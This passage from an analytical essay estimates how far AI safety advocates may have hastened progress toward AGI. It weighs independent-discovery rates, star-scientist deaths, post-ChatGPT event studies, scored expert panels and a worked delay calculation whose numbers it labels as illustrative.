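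Cottier's shortest estimate is that, if OpenAI hadn't published, it would have taken six months (1 to 18) for anyone else to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. The estimates are for slightly different questions, but the spread from 6 to 18 months gives a fair idea of how precise the method is for the best-documented step.

RLHF is a worse case because OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had published the basic method in 2017. Meta released Llama 2, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in July 2023, seven and a half months after ChatGPT, but it had six years of other people's papers to work from. The lag behind ChatGPT shows how fast a rich company can copy a popular product, but we can learn almost nothing from it about when Meta would have thought of RLHF.

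### When two people have the same idea

Another way to estimate how long rivals would have needed is to measure how often people make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and concluded, according to AcaWiki's summary, that inventions don't depend on any single inventor once the preconditions exist. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily.

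Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, argues that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. For AGI, the dispute is about attention. Computing was getting cheaper for everybody, but the safety movement may have supplied a good part of the attention.

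The old lists also leave out every discovery that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects attempts to count both single and multiple discoveries. In 1966, 1.2% of 1,947 academics said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten before they were finished. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results before publication, more than one team worked on 2.9% of proteins. American patent disputes suggest a rate of only 0.02%.

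Clancy turns these rates into waiting times. If there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else publishes an idea, the chance that nobody does within 20 years is 54% to 67%. At 2.5% a year, the average wait is about 40 years. Taken literally, these figures would make every contributor to AI nearly irreplaceable.

But according to Clancy's subtitle, independent discovery is relatively common for "ideas we know will be big". If the yearly chance is 50%, the average wait falls to about a year and a half. So the result depends mostly on when people could tell that large language models would be big. Cottier's evidence suggests that even Google wasn't sure before GPT-3. A very high yearly chance seems right after 2020, but it is much harder to choose one for 2015.

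Wars have come closer to an experiment, because they separated groups of scientists. When the First World War cut scientists off from their colleagues on the other side, their citations of enemy papers fell by 85%, and the two camps drifted towards different topics. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians worked out results that Americans still hadn't found decades later. One Harvard mathematician had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague helped him with it. This is decent evidence that a separate community can make a lot of progress without finding the same things. Still, the total output of American mathematics didn't change much when the Soviet results arrived, which suggests that the Americans had been making progress in other areas.

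### Fields that lose a leading scientist

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) used deaths to study how fields develop without particular people. It identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared 3,076 narrow subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived.

After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier work, and wrote a disproportionate share of the papers that later became highly cited. Within five years they had fully offset the collaborators' decline.

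If AI worked like this, removing Yudkowsky or Christiano would slow it little in the long run. A field that at first ran 10% slower and recovered steadily over five years would lose 0.1 × 5 / 2 = 0.25 years, or three months. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as particle physics, where capital needs concentrate the work in a few big teams. Training GPT-4 looks more like particle physics than like biology research. Removing the whole movement would also remove the star's collaborators. And a paper count doesn't measure how fast a field approaches a particular goal.

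### Following the money after ChatGPT

An event study compares what happened after an event with what would have been expected without it. For ChatGPT, a researcher could collect quarterly figures for investment, hiring or chip orders from, say, 2015 onwards. The researcher would then use the figures from before the release on 30 November 2022 to forecast the later ones, and subtract the forecast from the actual figures. Alternatively, the researcher could find a comparison group that ChatGPT affected less, and subtract that group's change from the change in the affected group.

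Recent studies show that economists can do this, but that it easily fails. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) treats November 2022 as the event in four yearly comparisons. Three fail the usual check for whether the groups were diverging before the event, so any later gap could just continue that earlier trend. The fourth, on employment growth, passes and finds no effect.

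Company-level data may work better. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) looks at firms' total capital spending over the three quarters after the release of Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. The researchers measured each firm's exposure to AI just before the release. Firms one standard deviation more exposed spent about 9.6% more, after controlling for their spending a year earlier. Researchers could repeat this for ChatGPT, using exposures from November 2022. But heavily exposed firms may have planned their data centres long before Claude Code 2.0 came out, so this association doesn't show that the release caused the extra spending.

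Share prices react within days, which helps to separate the effect of one release from the next. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases of leading models and finds that shares of highly exposed companies beat the others in the days around those releases. But its calendar lists DeepSeek's R1 model twice, once for the launch on 20 January 2025 and once for a week later, when American investors noticed. ChatGPT's effect on investors built up over months, so a researcher could get a different answer with almost any choice of date.

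Public enthusiasm is an even poorer measure. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) follows Chinese firms that had tended to talk about AI more than they invested in it. After ChatGPT's release, they talked about AI even more, while their real investment fell relative to other firms in the same industries.

Finding a comparison group is the hard part. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) estimates the effect on programmers with a synthetic comparison, which is a mix of unaffected places weighted so that their past resembles that of the affected ones. This is possible because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT everywhere. But investors everywhere could read about ChatGPT, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

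The remaining option is to compare actual investment with a forecast, but forecasts of AI investment are poor. Private AI investment in 2023 was roughly $96 billion. If forecasts typically miss by 20%, the error is about $19 billion, and an effect would have to reach about $38 billion to pass the usual test of statistical significance. An effect the size of Habryka's $10 billion would be undetectable. A few deals can also swing the total, since *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* puts very large deals at about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion, became public in January 2023. A careless event study would attribute all of it to ChatGPT, even though newspapers had reported the talks in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

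Analysts' published forecasts for Nvidia's sales might be a better baseline, because they date from before ChatGPT and nobody can adjust them now. Chip orders are also more closely tied to AI research than investment in general is. But even a perfect event study would only produce a dollar figure to replace Habryka's guess of $10 billion. It wouldn't improve his guess about how much an extra dollar hastens AGI.

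### Asking experts and scoring them

Judgement may be the best available evidence for links that leave no records and have no rivals whose timing could be compared. Risk analysts make such judgement more disciplined with a method that Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University, developed for subjects such as nuclear accidents, where decisions can't wait for data. Experts give ranges instead of single figures, and they also answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers weight the experts' other answers by their scores on these questions. Cooke and Louis Goossens reviewed 45 such panels in 2008 and found that weighting by score usually beat a plain average, but a critic found that much of the advantage disappeared when he tested the weights on questions that hadn't been used to set them.

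Here the organisers would need panels that have read different things. A reasonable start would be six historians of AI, six chip engineers, six people without ties to the movement who have worked at large labs, and six economists of innovation. They should answer privately, then read one another's reasons and answer again, and the organisers should publish both rounds. The organisers could ask them the following question:

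> On 1 January 2015, every person on the attached list loses interest in AI. They take jobs of similar pay and prestige elsewhere, and never again work on AI, fund it or write about it. The list contains the people who the organisers judge worked on AI or funded it mainly to prevent a catastrophe. Nothing before that date changes, and everyone else reacts as you would expect. The milestone is the first day on which any adult in the United States can use, for $20 a month or less, a chatbot that correctly answers at least 60% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The organisers treat 30 November 2022 as the actual date. (a) How many months later or earlier would the milestone have come? What is your middle estimate, which figure do you think has a 5% chance of being too high, and which has a 5% chance of being too low? (b) Which organisation would most likely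 have reached the milestone first, and what would have held it up? (c) Setting the list aside, if the milestone had come exactly 12 months later than it did, how many months later would an AI system first be able to do nine out of ten remote office jobs as well as the average person in them, at no higher cost? What are your same three figures for this delay?

Part (a) asks for the speed-up at a product, and part (c) for the pass-through from there to something like AGI. The wording gives the people on the list a reason to be absent that doesn't otherwise affect AI. It also forces the organisers to decide who belongs there. Whether Schulman does is roughly what Habryka and Christiano argued about, so they could ask half the panel with him on the list and half without. Starting in 2015 leaves out Yudkowsky's early writing and DeepMind's first money, which would need a version of their own.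 (MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, is himself a safety researcher. The panel has to imagine using his test in a world where he might never have written it.)

The scored questions should resemble the real ones. One example is how many days Meta's team needed to produce its copy of GPT-3 (78 by Cottier's figure, including 33 for training). Others could come from the history of science, such as how much wartime citations fell (85%). If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 questions and only 14 of the ranges contain the answer, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because someone whose ranges really were right 90% of the time would do that badly only about once in 90 attempts.

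The weakness is that an expert can be very good at guessing how long projects took but very bad at imagining a world without OpenAI. Scoring can't detect this, because nobody will ever learn the answer to part (a). Cottier's interviews suggest that experts' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. He gave his expert's estimate of "about a year" a weight of only 20%, but the expert's explanation, that other labs didn't yet see scale as the main ingredient, fits everything else he found.

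### Putting the links together

Suppose these methods have produced a range for each link in one chain. The numbers here are invented to show how the calculation works. Without the introduction to Thiel, DeepMind would have received its first money 1, 6 or 24 months later. The first model like GPT-3 would have been delayed by 10%, 30% or 70% of that time, and AGI by 20%, 50% or 90% of the delay to that model. In each case, the middle value has a probability of 40% and the other two have 30% each.

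Multiplying the middle values gives 6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.9 months. A simulation instead picks one value for each link at random, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because there are only 27 combinations here, one can calculate exactly what a long simulation would show.

The result depends on how the links are correlated. They might be positively correlated, because all three reflect how many other people were ready to do the same things. If hardly anyone was, the founders would have waited a long time for money, and nobody would have made up the delay afterwards. If many others were about to enter the field, the wait would have been short and they would soon have caught up. But the links could also be negatively correlated, because catch-up may recover a larger share of a longer delay.

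| How the links are related | Average | Median | Middle 80% of results | Chance of more than 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1.9 months | 0.8 | 0.1 to 3.8 | 10% |
| Long delays survive best, half the time | 3.4 months | 0.9 | 0.02 to 15 | 20% |
| Long delays survive best, always | 4.9 months | 0.9 | 0.02 to 15 | 30% |
| Long delays survive worst, always | 0.7 months | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0% |

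The people in this table agree about every link, but their average speed-ups differ by a factor of seven. Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.9 months, which is close to the median in most rows. It could be only a fifth of the expected speed-up, because a small number of histories in which everything goes the same way contribute most of the average. In the third row, the 30% of histories with a speed-up of 15 months contribute more than 90% of the average.

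A fuller simulation would draw dates instead of delays. For each simulated history, it would draw a date when each alternative investor might have paid and when each rival might have built a large model, then use the earliest date. Thiel, Musk and Google could then replace one another where that is realistic.

DeepMind's old emails are the first record worth looking for, because they could lower the upper limit of this calculation. If they showed that another investor was ready to pay within a month, the first link would shrink to one month. The speed-up through this route would then be at most 1 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 months, or 19 days, even with the highest values for the other two links.
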